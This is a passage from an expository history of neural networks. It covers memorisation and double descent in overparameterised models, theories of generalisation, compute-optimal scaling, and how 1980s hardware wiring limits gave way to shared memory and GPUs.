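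Krizhevsky and his co-authors justified this design with an argument similar to that of Geman and colleagues. They wrote that even ImageNet is too small to specify the task of object recognition, so the model needs a lot of prior knowledge to make up for the missing data. But the built-in part of their network was small. The five convolutional layers held at most 5% of the weights, and the other 57 million or so were in ordinary, fully connected layers. The network had to learn its 1,000 categories from labels, whereas Geman and colleagues had expected that categorisation "must be largely built in".

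Some prior knowledge also entered through the data. Geman and colleagues built tolerance for shifts and distortions into their measure of distance between digits. In 2003, Simard and colleagues got a similar benefit by adding warped copies of digits to their training data. They still had to know that a warped 7 is a 7, but they did not have to design a representation that accounted for it.

The prediction about data failed. Image datasets had tens of thousands of labelled pictures until shortly before 2012. ImageNet grew to more than 15 million by taking photographs from the web and paying people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The contest's 1.2 million images were 6,000 times the number of digits in each 1992 training set. Language models went further by learning to predict the next word, which requires no labels. Even so, GPT-3 had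 fewer than two training tokens for each of its weights, and neighbouring tokens are far from independent examples.

Geman and colleagues were right that faster hardware does not reduce the number of examples a network needs. But hardware limits how many examples a network can use, and the 2012 network took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. Krizhevsky and his co-authors expected both faster processors and bigger datasets to improve their results.

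The premise about extrapolation was the most important one, and it was only partly right. A million photographs cover a tiny fraction of possible images, so the 2012 network had to generalise to pictures unlike any it had seen. Geman and colleagues assumed that a general preference for smooth or simple functions would rarely be enough for this. Experiments in the 1990s suggested that the preference built into gradient descent was more useful than Geman and colleagues had thought, at least on small problems. On ImageNet, a little added structure and far more data were enough to make that preference work.

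## Networks that fit their training data exactly

A network with enough weights can answer every training example correctly, and for decades statisticians took this as a sign of failure. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error is "overfit to the training data" and usually does badly on new examples. Such a model has copied the noise in the answers along with the pattern.

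In 2000, Caruana and colleagues fitted polynomials to 21 points taken from a smooth wave, with a little noise added. A polynomial of order 10 followed the wave well. One of order 20, which has 21 coefficients and so can pass through every point, strayed from the wave between the points. A network with 151 weights, about seven per point, fitted the same data well.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much standard image networks can memorise. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so a network could get the labels right only by memorising them. The table shows their results without any of the usual measures against overfitting. With the true labels, all four networks classified every training image correctly.

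| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One fully connected hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

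Guessing gives 10% accuracy. The networks took only a small constant factor longer to memorise the random labels than to learn the true ones, and they could also memorise labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes, although the researchers had not tuned any settings for the task.

A network can memorise its training data with few weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer of rectified units can produce any chosen outputs for n different inputs if it has 2n + d weights, where d is the number of values in each input. The network first reduces each input to a different number. Each example has its own hidden unit, which switches on just below that example's number and corrects the output there without changing the outputs for smaller numbers. If three examples are reduced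 to 1, 2 and 3 and the units switch on at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, output weights of 2, −6 and 10 produce the outputs 1, 0 and 1. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, the construction needs about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

### Bounds that ignore the labels

The images, the network and the training method were the same with true and random labels. The small Inception network had a gap of 14 percentage points between training and test accuracy with true labels, and of 90 points with random ones. Any valid limit on this gap that does not depend on the labels has to cover both cases, so it cannot be below 90 points. For the true labels, such a limit is useless. This affects several kinds of guarantee:

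- Bounds based on the VC dimension depend only on which labellings the network could produce.
- *Rademacher complexity* measures how closely a class of models can match random labels of 1 and −1. Networks that memorise random labels score about 1, the highest value, at which the bound allows any error.
- *Uniform stability* limits how much the trained model can change when one training example is replaced. The limit has to hold for every possible set of labels.

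Bartlett's 1998 bound depends on the size of the weights instead of their number, but Zhang and colleagues pointed out that it does not apply to networks with rectified units.

The random-label experiment rules out the idea that these networks are simple despite their many weights, if "simple" means that a network can produce only a few labellings. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, such a network would have failed to fit the random labels.

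The usual measures against overfitting do not explain the good results either. Randomly cropping the images and applying weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%, although weight decay did stop the small AlexNet from learning the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks were still learning from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

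### A peak in linear regression

Linear regression, which predicts a weighted sum of its inputs, shows how an exact fit can be either disastrous or harmless. Suppose the right answer is always 0, but a measurement error makes the answer in the only training example 1. If the model has a single input, which is 0.1 in that example, its weight must be 10 to fit the example. For a new example with an input of 1, the model then predicts 10, a squared error of 100.

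If the model has nine more inputs, each with a value of 1 in the training example, many sets of ten weights fit that example exactly. The set with the smallest sum of squares has a weight of about 0.01 on the original input and 0.11 on each of the others. If the inputs of a new example are 1 or −1 at random, their contributions mostly cancel, and the squared error is about 0.11 on average. With 100 inputs in total, it is about 0.01. The model still reproduces the measurement error exactly in training, but the error now has little effect on new predictions.

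Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives approximate formulas for many examples with random inputs. With n examples and d weights, noise in the answers adds an error of d/(n − d) times the variance of the noise if there are more examples than weights, and n/(d − n) times the variance if there are fewer. For 100 examples, the formulas give these values:

| Weights | Error due to noise, as a multiple of the noise variance |
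|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 99 |
| 100 | grows without limit |
| 101 | 100 |
| 110 | 10 |
| 200 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

At 100 weights, exactly one setting fits the data. The last example is mostly a combination of the earlier ones, with only a small component of its own. The model has to use this component to fit the noise in that example's answer, which takes huge weights, just as the input of 0.1 did. With more weights than examples, many settings fit, and some have small weights.

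Noise is only part of the error, because a large model can also miss some of the real pattern. If the useful information is spread evenly over 1,000 inputs, 100 examples recover only about a tenth of it. So the error may not end up lower than it was before the peak. In simulations, *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026) found that the error fell again after the peak only when the signal-to-noise ratio was at least 2.

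The formulas also imply that adding training data can increase the error. For a model with 1,000 weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and true weights whose squares add up to 1, the error rises from 0.19 with 900 examples to 1.0 with 990, then falls to 0.1 with 1,100.

### Double descent in networks

Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and named it double descent. They trained networks on 10,000 MNIST digits, fixing the first layer's weights at random values and adjusting only the output weights. With 10,000 hidden units, one per training example, the network could not classify new digits. Adding more units improved accuracy dramatically, and the larger networks outperformed the best network with fewer than 10,000 units.

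They then trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Each digit has ten outputs, so there were 40,000 outputs to fit, and the error peaked at about that many weights, or roughly 50 hidden units. To see the peak clearly, they started each network that had fewer weights than this from the trained weights of a smaller one. When they started every network from random weights instead, the results varied much more, but the peak was still visible.

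By the same count, fitting ImageNet exactly would take about a billion weights (a million images times a thousand classes), so Belkin and colleagues thought the classical trade-off still described many ImageNet networks. Their estimate is probably too high for classification, because the Inception network that learned 95% of the random ImageNet labels has fewer than 25 million weights. Ranking the right class first is easier than producing a target value for each of 1,000 classes.

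In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tested networks closer to those in practical use. They trained 18-layer residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with 15% of the labels made wrong, for 4,000 passes through the data. As the width increased, the test error fell, rose to a peak where the network could just fit the training set, and then fell again. The standard width was beyond the peak.

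They also replaced the number of weights with a better measure, the *effective model complexity*. This is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. It depends on the labels and the length of training as well as on the network. They conjectured that trouble arises when this number is close to the number of training examples, and they approached that point in three ways:

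- **Size.** Convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers all had a range of sizes in which a larger network did worse.
- **Training time.** With noisy labels, the test error of a large network fell, rose and fell again within a single training run.
- **Data.** Some translation networks did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the larger set moved the peak to their size.

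The conjecture is informal because Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to decide how close to zero the training error must be, and they could not predict how wide the troublesome range would be. The peak in test error is also a limited danger in practice, since it was strongest when they added wrong labels and early stopping usually removed it. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, test error only levelled off, although CIFAR-100 produced a peak without added noise.

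All of this is consistent with the equation that splits error into bias and variance. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the variance explodes near the peak and can fall again beyond it. Geman and colleagues were wrong to expect variance to keep growing with network size.

### The forgotten observations

Belkin and colleagues suggested several reasons why earlier researchers might have overlooked the pattern. Statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of inputs, and people who trained networks used early stopping, which hides the peak. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, replied that researchers had in fact seen it several times:

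- In 1989 Vallet and colleagues found it in experiments on artificial data, using linear regression with the smallest weights that fit. They varied the number of examples instead of the number of weights.
- In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues proved for certain very large models that the error falls as soon as the number of examples moves away from the number of weights in either direction.
- In 1998 Skurichina and Duin improved a classifier at the peak by adding random, useless inputs.
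- In 2000 Duin published curves on real data that closely resemble those of Belkin and colleagues.

Evidence that extra weights can reduce error existed three years before Geman and colleagues published their argument. But the first two results appeared in physics journals, and because they concerned linear models, they did not establish that large networks would work.

The early studies also found methods whose error had no peak, such as the linear support vector machine in Duin's experiments. Researchers who moved from neural networks to support vector machines in the 1990s would therefore have had little reason to look for a second descent.

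### Gradient descent and small weights

Beyond the peak, many settings of the weights fit the training data, and training has to end at one that generalises. One explanation is that gradient descent leads to such a setting. In linear regression, each step changes the weights by a multiple of some example's inputs. If the weights start at zero, they therefore end as a combination of the training examples' inputs, and the only such combination that fits every example is the setting with the smallest weights. Gradient descent would find the weights of 0.01 and 0.11 in the ten-input example this way.

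Smaller weights can go with smoother functions. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points using 40 random hidden units, then again using 4,000. The larger model's curve was much smoother, and its output weights had a Euclidean norm of 159, compared with 695 for the smaller model.

But smaller weights do not always mean lower error. Zhang and colleagues classified MNIST digits with a linear method of this kind, which fitted the training set exactly without regularization, and got a test error of 1.2%. When they first processed the images with a wavelet transform, which picks out local patterns, the error halved to 0.6% even though the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390. They concluded that small weights were "only a very small piece" of the explanation.

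Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, doubts that gradient descent is necessary for generalisation. He cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until a set fit the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. In his view, weights that fit the data and generalise occupy far more of the space of possible weights than those that fit but don't generalise, and this advantage grows with network size. But drawing weights at random is practical only for small problems, so these experiments don't show that the training method is irrelevant for large ones. Caruana and colleagues had found that conjugate gradient overfitted a curve that backpropagation fitted well, so the training method can matter.

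### Benign overfitting

Fitting noise exactly can be harmless if the noise ends up where it hardly affects predictions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the smallest weights that fit. The inputs vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Apart from constants, the noise adds an error of

noise variance × (k/n + n/R)

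where n is the number of examples, k the number of strong directions and R the effective number of weak ones. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, both fractions are 0.01, so only about 2% of the noise variance remains. With 2,000 weak directions, n/R alone is 0.5. A harmless exact fit therefore requires far more weights than examples, the reverse of the old rule.

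The weak directions must also be weak enough. If they varied as much as the strong ones, they would absorb the pattern as well as the noise, as in the case where fitting 100 examples recovered a tenth of the information. But if they barely vary, the model needs enormous weights to store the noise in them.

These conditions are demanding, and the theorem also assumes that the true relationship is linear. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) proves that without this assumption, the predictions of the smallest weights that fit the data generally do not approach the best possible predictions, however much data there is. Bartlett and colleagues therefore show that an exact fit to noisy data can be harmless, but not that it typically is. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, errors rose as more labels were wrong, although the network also had fewer correct labels to learn from.

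### A preference for simplicity

Wilson argues that theory from before the deep learning boom accounts for all this. A model can allow complicated solutions but prefer the simpler of two that fit equally well. His example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows for higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. Caruana and colleagues' polynomial of order 20 had no preference for simpler solutions. Wilson also reproduced the experiment with partly wrong labels using a Gaussian process, which is not a neural network.

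The guarantee he relies on gives every possible trained model a share of a fixed budget of probability before anyone sees the data. It states that, with high confidence,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where P is the share of the model that training produced, n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If models with short descriptions get larger shares, ln(1/P) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed file. For 50,000 examples and a file of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), the last term is about 0.24, so the test error is at most about 24 points above the training error. A model whose file cannot shrink below 50 million bits gets no useful guarantee.

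Unlike the VC bound, this bound gives different results for true and random labels. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits even with the best compression, so the formula's limit on the error exceeds 100%. A network that has found a pattern can be compressed into a much smaller file. Wilson cites a 2022 guarantee, obtained with such methods, that a network with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 images, with 95% confidence.

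This answers Zhang and colleagues, who had written that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such enormous networks are simple. It does not explain why training finds a compressible solution, and a user has to train the network before measuring its file size. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models compress better. His account is partly compatible with the one based on gradient descent, since gradient descent may be one source of the preference for compressible solutions.

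### Theory in 2026

Recent work explains the peak better than it explains why large networks succeed. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) compared single networks with averages over many networks trained on random labels. Near the peak, the single networks did much worse, which suggests that the peak comes largely from relying on one arbitrary solution among those that fit the training data. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a peak in image generators too, but the bias started to rise before the peak, which the classical account does not predict.

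According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can calculate the whole curve for linear models and kernel methods, but a complete theory "remains elusive". In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic but call present understanding "primitive". They write that networks generalise better than classical theories can guarantee or explain. They want a theory that accurately predicts average behaviour, as physics does for gases, instead of worst-case guarantees. Most of the theorems behind the old ceiling arguments were worst-case results.

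Wilson disagrees with Simon and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. A bound based on compression can certify the performance of a network that already exists. Predicting from first principles how well a planned network will do is harder, and nobody can yet do it in general.

### Matching the size of a network to its data

Exact fitting is mostly not an issue for large language models, because they train on so much text that they usually process most of it only once. Wilson notes that many of them do not have more weights than training examples.

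Developers still match the number of weights in a language model to the amount of training text, but for a different reason. The arithmetic needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a fixed amount of arithmetic allows either a large model trained on little text or a smaller one trained on more. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models to find the best balance. They concluded that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer who can do four times as much arithmetic should double both.

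To test whether a smaller model trained on more text would perform better, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one per weight. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, although the two took about the same amount of computation to train.

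Developers have since trained models on even more text per weight. Meta trained both the 8-billion-weight and 405-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 and 37 tokens per weight respectively. Training a small model on so much text uses the training budget inefficiently, but the result is cheaper to run than a larger model of similar quality.

These ratios exceed the old rule of ten examples per weight, but they do not show that the rule was right. Hoffmann and colleagues were looking for the best use of computation, and GPT-3 had worked well with far fewer tokens per weight than the rule required.

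The old worry about overfitting is more justified when training examples are scarce. Caruana and colleagues, who used small training sets, reported that "nets of all sizes overfit some problems". On the pronunciation task, even small networks got considerably worse when trained too long, so keeping a network small did not prevent overfitting.

Malik wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that "over-fitting fears are overblown" and that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was no longer so crucial. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results only partly support him. Without data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, their Inception network classified 99.5% of the training images correctly but only 59.8% of the test images. With all three, training accuracy was 92.2% and test accuracy was 77.8%. Data augmentation alone raised test accuracy to 73.0%, so most of the gain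 came from more varied training examples.

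## Connection limits in hardware

If every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, the number of connections grows with the square of the layers' width. Two layers of 10,000 units each have 100 million connections, and two layers of a million units each have a trillion. Nerve fibres in a brain can run in three dimensions, but a computer chip is flat, with a few layers of metal wiring. Engineers in the 1980s calculated that giving every connection its own wire would soon fill a chip.

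### Wires and weights on a flat chip

The most compact layout for two fully connected layers puts one layer's units along the left edge of the chip and the other's along the bottom. Each unit on the left has a horizontal wire, each unit at the bottom a vertical one, and a small device at each crossing holds a weight. The hardware panel in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), an assessment for the US Defense Department's research agency, pointed out that this layout wastes very little silicon on wiring. However, every connection still needs its own device.

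The areas in the table follow from the dimensions in Bailey and Hammerstrom's *How to Make a Billion Connections* (1986). The wires are one micrometre wide and one micrometre apart, one bit of memory takes up 50 square micrometres, and each weight has four bits.

| Units per layer | Connections | Area of the crossing wires | Area of the stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.04 cm² | 2 cm² |
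| 10,000 | 100 million | 4 cm² | 200 cm² |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 4 m² | 200 m² |

According to the technical report *Connectivity Analysis* (1988), manufacturing faults made conventional chips larger than about one square centimetre uneconomical. So even two layers of 1,000 units would not have fitted on one chip.

If the units are spread over the chip in a flat array, the wires take up most of the space. Hammerstrom, in *The Connectivity Analysis of Simple Association*, showed that the wiring area per unit then grows as the cube of the number of inputs, even if each unit connects only to its nearest neighbours. The reason is roughly as follows:

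- A unit with k inputs needs k wires, and the average wire has to cross about √k units.
- If each unit takes up an area A, neighbouring units are √A apart, so the unit's wires have a total length proportional to k × √k × √A.
- The wires have to fit into the area A, so A is proportional to k × √k × √A. Dividing by √A and squaring shows that A is proportional to k³.

Doubling the inputs therefore takes eight times the area. Hammerstrom wrote that many existing neural network models scaled poorly in learning time and connections, "precluding large implementations".

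Bailey and Hammerstrom calculated the wiring for a million units, each connected to its nearest thousand. The wires would push neighbouring units more than a centimetre apart, and the average wire would be about 14 cm long. The billion wires would have a total length of about 137,000 km. Each wire and the gap beside it take up a width of two micrometres, so the wires would cover 275 m², or 92 m² on each of three metal layers. The weights would need only 0.2 m². Placing the units along the edges would reduce the wiring area to about 4 m², but Hammerstrom noted that such layouts suit only a limited number of units and restrict how the units can compute.

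### Taking turns on shared wires

Bailey and Hammerstrom thought a billion connections was close to the maximum for any reasonable technology, but they did not conclude that a network of this size was impossible. A wire can carry millions of signals per second, while a nerve cell takes milliseconds to respond. Many connections can therefore take turns on the same wire, which is called *multiplexing*. Each message then needs an address, and the machine needs memory to store the addresses. The table shows their estimates for a billion connections.

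| Design | Silicon area | Average time for an update |
|---|---|---|
| A wire for every connection | 92 m² | 0.0014 ms |
| Grid, in which processors pass messages to their neighbours | 2.9 m² | 960 ms |
| Hypercube, in which processors also have links to some distant ones | 1.4 m² | 350 ms |
| Broadcast hierarchy | 0.7 m² | 0.55 ms |

In the broadcast hierarchy, each processor simulates 16 units. Four processors share a *bus*, a wire that delivers every message to all of them. Four such groups share a larger bus, and so on. When a unit changes state, it sends its address once, on the smallest bus that reaches all its targets. Each processor with a connection to that unit then looks up the weight in its own memory. The whole machine would need about a third as much silicon as a VAX 11/780, a common computer of the time.

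Bailey and Hammerstrom had applied for a patent on the broadcast hierarchy, and their comparison left out many parts that a real machine would need, so their ranking of the shared designs is open to doubt. But the direct design needed about 130 times as much silicon as the best shared design, a gap too large for the missing parts to close. Two years later, in *Why VLSI implementations of associative VLCNs require connection multiplexing*, Bailey and Hammerstrom (1988) concluded that networks with many distant connections have to share wires.

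The most detailed wiring calculations of the time thus supported building a particular kind of machine. They limited how far neural networks could scale only on the assumption that each connection needs its own physical wire or device.

### What machines could hold in 1988

Bernard Widrow, who had suggested the rule of ten examples per weight, led the expert panels for the DARPA study. The panels heard about 250 presentations between October 1987 and February 1988. They rated each machine by how many connections it could store and how many it could process per second. Processing one connection takes a multiplication and an addition.

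| Machine | Connections stored | Connections per second |
|---|---|---|
| PC/AT personal computer | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| VAX | 32 million | 100,000 |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 64 million | 13 million |
| MX-1/16, an experimental machine (projected) | 50 million | 120 million |
| Human brain (estimate) | 100 trillion | 10,000 trillion |

None of these machines came close to the billion connections per second that the panels attributed to a fly. The Connection Machine had 65,536 small processors but was slower than the Cray, which had one or two, partly because of communication between processors. *Communications Architecture in the Connection Machine System* (1987) gives neural networks as an example of the most difficult communication pattern, in which every sender has many receivers and every receiver has many senders.

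The panel on simulation estimated that a military vision system would need between 5 billion and 3 trillion connections per second. It expected ordinary processors and memory to improve about tenfold by the end of the century, which would be enough for most signal processing and some speech recognition. Vision, however, seemed "beyond the capability of the evolution of current technology during this century". The panel claimed this limit only for the period up to 2000, and networks did not master ordinary photographs until 2012. But it greatly underestimated ordinary processors, whose speed rose far more than tenfold by 2000.

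The study was the largest official assessment of its time, and its overview was much too optimistic about special hardware. It forecast that new chips and optical devices would make it possible to store 10 billion connections and process a trillion per second within five or six years. It concluded that neural network research would face no major hardware bottleneck in that period if the technology received balanced support. Single processors reached a trillion connections per second only around 2010, and they were graphics processors.

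### Chips with a device for every weight

Several laboratories built chips with a separate device for each connection. In the analog ones, each device passes a current that depends on its input and its weight, and the currents add up on a shared wire without further circuitry. The chip therefore processes all its connections at once.

Intel announced its analog chip, the ETANN, in 1989. According to the Computer History Museum, it had 64 units and 10,240 weights, and the columnist John C. Dvorak wrote that "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) describes a Bell Labs chip with 256 units. Each unit had 128 connections, and each weight could take only two values. The chip processed over 100 billion connections per second, about 2,000 times as many as the Cray, and used less than a watt.

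These chips were fast but could hold only small networks. The 60 million weights of the 2012 ImageNet network would have required about 1,800 of the Bell Labs chips or 5,900 of Intel's. Digital chips with separate circuits for every weight could hold even fewer weights. The DARPA study's hardware panel estimated that a ten-bit weight with its own adder would take about 750 transistors, which left room for roughly 200 weights on a chip.

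In *Physical Broadcast Structure*, Rudnick and Hammerstrom (1988) proposed combining analog units with shared digital wires. They hoped to fit a million units with a thousand connections each on one wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. Hammerstrom later gave up analog computation, and in *CNAPS* (1991) he and Tahara presented a fully digital chip, which they considered easier to manufacture, more precise and more flexible.

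The CNAPS chip had 64 processors that shared a bus, each with its own memory for weights. When the bus carried a unit's output, every processor multiplied it by the matching weight from its memory and added the result to a running total. A layer of 64 units with 64 inputs therefore took 64 steps instead of 4,096, and no pair of units needed its own wire. The chip held 256,000 eight-bit weights in 11 million transistors, or about 43 transistors per weight, and processed up to 1.6 billion connections per second. Its makers reported that it took six seconds to train a small network to pronounce English text.

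### Weights in ordinary memory

The CNAPS chip shows that the linking premise was false, because a weight does not need its own arithmetic circuit or its own wire to another unit. Weights can be stored in memory, and one fast circuit can fetch and use them in turn. Connecting two layers of 10,000 units with one-byte weights then takes 100 megabytes of memory and 100 million multiplications and additions. At 10 million per second, a typical speed for research machines in 1988, this takes ten seconds. At a trillion per second, it takes a ten-thousandth of a second. For layers of a million units, the times are 28 hours and one second. The limit is therefore computing time instead of chip area, and computing time falls as processors get faster.

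General-purpose computers had always run neural networks without a separate device for each connection. The chip designer Carver Mead, a pioneer of analog networks, recalls that in 1989 people assumed neural networks were programs running on general-purpose computers (Mead, 2022). Only engineers who wanted the speed of a brain, with all connections working at once, needed a separate device for each one.

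Convolution reduces memory further by sharing weights. The first layer of the 2012 network computed 96 features at each of 55 by 55 positions in the image, so its roughly 35,000 weights served about 105 million connections. A chip with a device for every connection would have needed 105 million devices, while a computer stores each weight once and uses it 3,025 times. Convolution does not reduce the arithmetic per connection, though, so large convolutional networks needed fast processors.

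Video games created a market for *graphics processors* (GPUs), which compute the colours of many pixels at once by running the same short program on each. Special neural network chips were expensive, soon outdated and hard to program, whereas ordinary computers already contained GPUs. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a GPU to run the network in a system that finds text in images. Processing many inputs in a single matrix multiplication made the network about 20 times as fast. The result was preliminary and covered only running the network, not training it.

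Five years later, in *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) reported cutting the training time of a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. They were working on pretraining with unlabelled data, for which they considered existing algorithms too slow for large applications. With this speedup, a researcher could try dozens of settings in the time that one had taken before.

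Researchers could also spread a network over many ordinary computers. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls this "scaling out", as opposed to "scaling up" with graphics processors. In 2012 researchers at Google and Stanford trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines. Bailey and Hammerstrom had called that size close to the maximum. The smaller ImageNet network of the same year was trained on just two graphics processors.

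Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, is among the largest networks whose size is public. It has about a trillion weights, enough to fully connect two layers of a million units each. That is 1,000 times Bailey and Hammerstrom's target and about 16,000 times the capacity of the Connection Machine in 1988, but only a hundredth of the DARPA study's estimate for the brain. Speed has grown more than storage. At peak speed, ten of Nvidia's H100 processors (2022), each performing about a quadrillion eight-bit multiply-and-add steps per second, would match the study's figure for the brain. These comparisons are loose because a synapse does more than multiply by a fixed number and the estimates for the brain are very rough.

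Hammerstrom expected very large networks to need mostly local connections, as in the brain. Storing weights in memory made this unnecessary. Language models multiply by large matrices in which every input affects every output, and graphics processors handle these matrices more efficiently than scattered connections.

### Memory traffic and energy

The DARPA study's simulation panel had already identified the drawback of shared wires. It expected bus speeds to keep limiting access to large memories, and it warned that delivering data would become a severe problem once a network had about as many processors as units.

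People who run large models now face this problem daily. The memory of a single H100 delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so fetching all the weights of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes about 21 milliseconds. The multiplications take only 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time when the model serves one user. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that each weight is fetched once and used many times. Oh and Jung had gained speed in the same way, by collecting their inputs into batches.

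Designers also put memory as close as possible to the arithmetic circuits. On an Intel chip for running neural networks, data stored beside those circuits arrived 1,000 times faster than data from main memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *10nm Ice Lake CPU Meets M.2*. But this nearby memory is small, so large models still have to fetch most of their weights from further away. Kimi K2 reduces this traffic by using only about 32 billion of its weights for each token.

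A model too large for one chip has to send results between chips, and training it also requires exchanging weight updates. The links between chips are slower than the wires within them, so each added processor eventually brings a smaller speedup.

Moving data takes energy too. Mark Horowitz calculated in *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014) that reading a number from main memory takes over 100 times as much energy as multiplying two numbers. A chip that multiplies inside the memory would avoid these reads, so some researchers have returned to analog arrays with a device for every weight. The available memory materials are poorly suited to this, partly because training needs devices that can change in many small, even steps.

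The wiring argument was therefore right that communication takes substantial time and energy. More connections make a network slower and more expensive to run, but they no longer prevent anyone from building it.

### Hooker's hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Neural networks are her main example. Backpropagation and convolution existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time performed operations one after another, while networks need many simple operations at once. Progress had to wait for graphics processors, which companies had developed for other purposes. Hooker warned that other ideas could now be held back in the same way, because chips designed for today's networks make them slow and expensive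 to test.

The history of graphics processors supports her claim about timing. Raina and colleagues made a network with 100 million weights practical without a new theory. Hardware's influence on network design is also plausible, since graphics processors are well suited to large dense matrices but not to the local, scattered connections that Hammerstrom expected.

Other evidence shows that hardware was not the only obstacle. The chips that Intel, Bell Labs and Hammerstrom's company, Adaptive Solutions, made for neural networks did not bring a breakthrough. The DARPA study collected 77 applications, and those that its panels examined in detail needed far less computation than the machines of 1988 could provide. The simulation panel suggested that researchers might not have known how to scale networks up, or might have had no access to the powerful machines, most of which cost over $100,000.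 Only the lack of access would fit Hooker's argument.

Her broader claim is harder to test, because nobody knows how the losing ideas would have done on hardware built for them. A method that fails on today's chips may be a poor method, or it may only be poorly suited to those chips. The slowness of neural networks in the 1980s was consistent with either explanation.

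## Data, compute and technique and what each contributed

Faster processors removed the hardware limit, but they arrived together with larger datasets and better training methods, so we cannot tell from the success of 2012 which of the three caused it. Hinton says neural networks had mainly lacked computing power and labelled data.

In his 2012 lecture on how researchers had abandoned backpropagation, he argued that the obstacle had been practical rather than theoretical. He said computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers had started deep networks with weights that were too small. *A brief history of deep learning*, Gao's lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, lists a later version of this explanation, in which the datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers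 had also used "the wrong type of non-linearity", meaning the squashing curve.

Neither version includes a calculation, but two networks show what the figures could refer to. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The table compares it with the ImageNet network of 2012. The multiplication counts cover only the forward pass, and the 2012 count is calculated from the layer sizes.

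| | Digits, 1989 | ImageNet, 2012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | 165 |
| Weights | 9,760 | 60 million | 6,100 |
| Multiplications per image | 64,000 | 720 million | 11,000 |
| Passes through the training set | 23 | 90 | 4 |
| Multiplications in the whole training run | 11 billion | 78 million billion | 7 million |

A factor of "hundreds" fits the gap in labelled images, and "millions" fits the gap in arithmetic. LeCun's training run took three days on his workstation. At that speed, the 2012 run would have taken about 60,000 years.

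The size of a gap does not show how much closing it contributed, though, because the two networks also differ in their units, starting weights and protection against overfitting. Hinton's diagnosis is therefore a hypothesis, and the best evidence for or against it comes from experiments that changed only one thing.

### The 2012 ImageNet network

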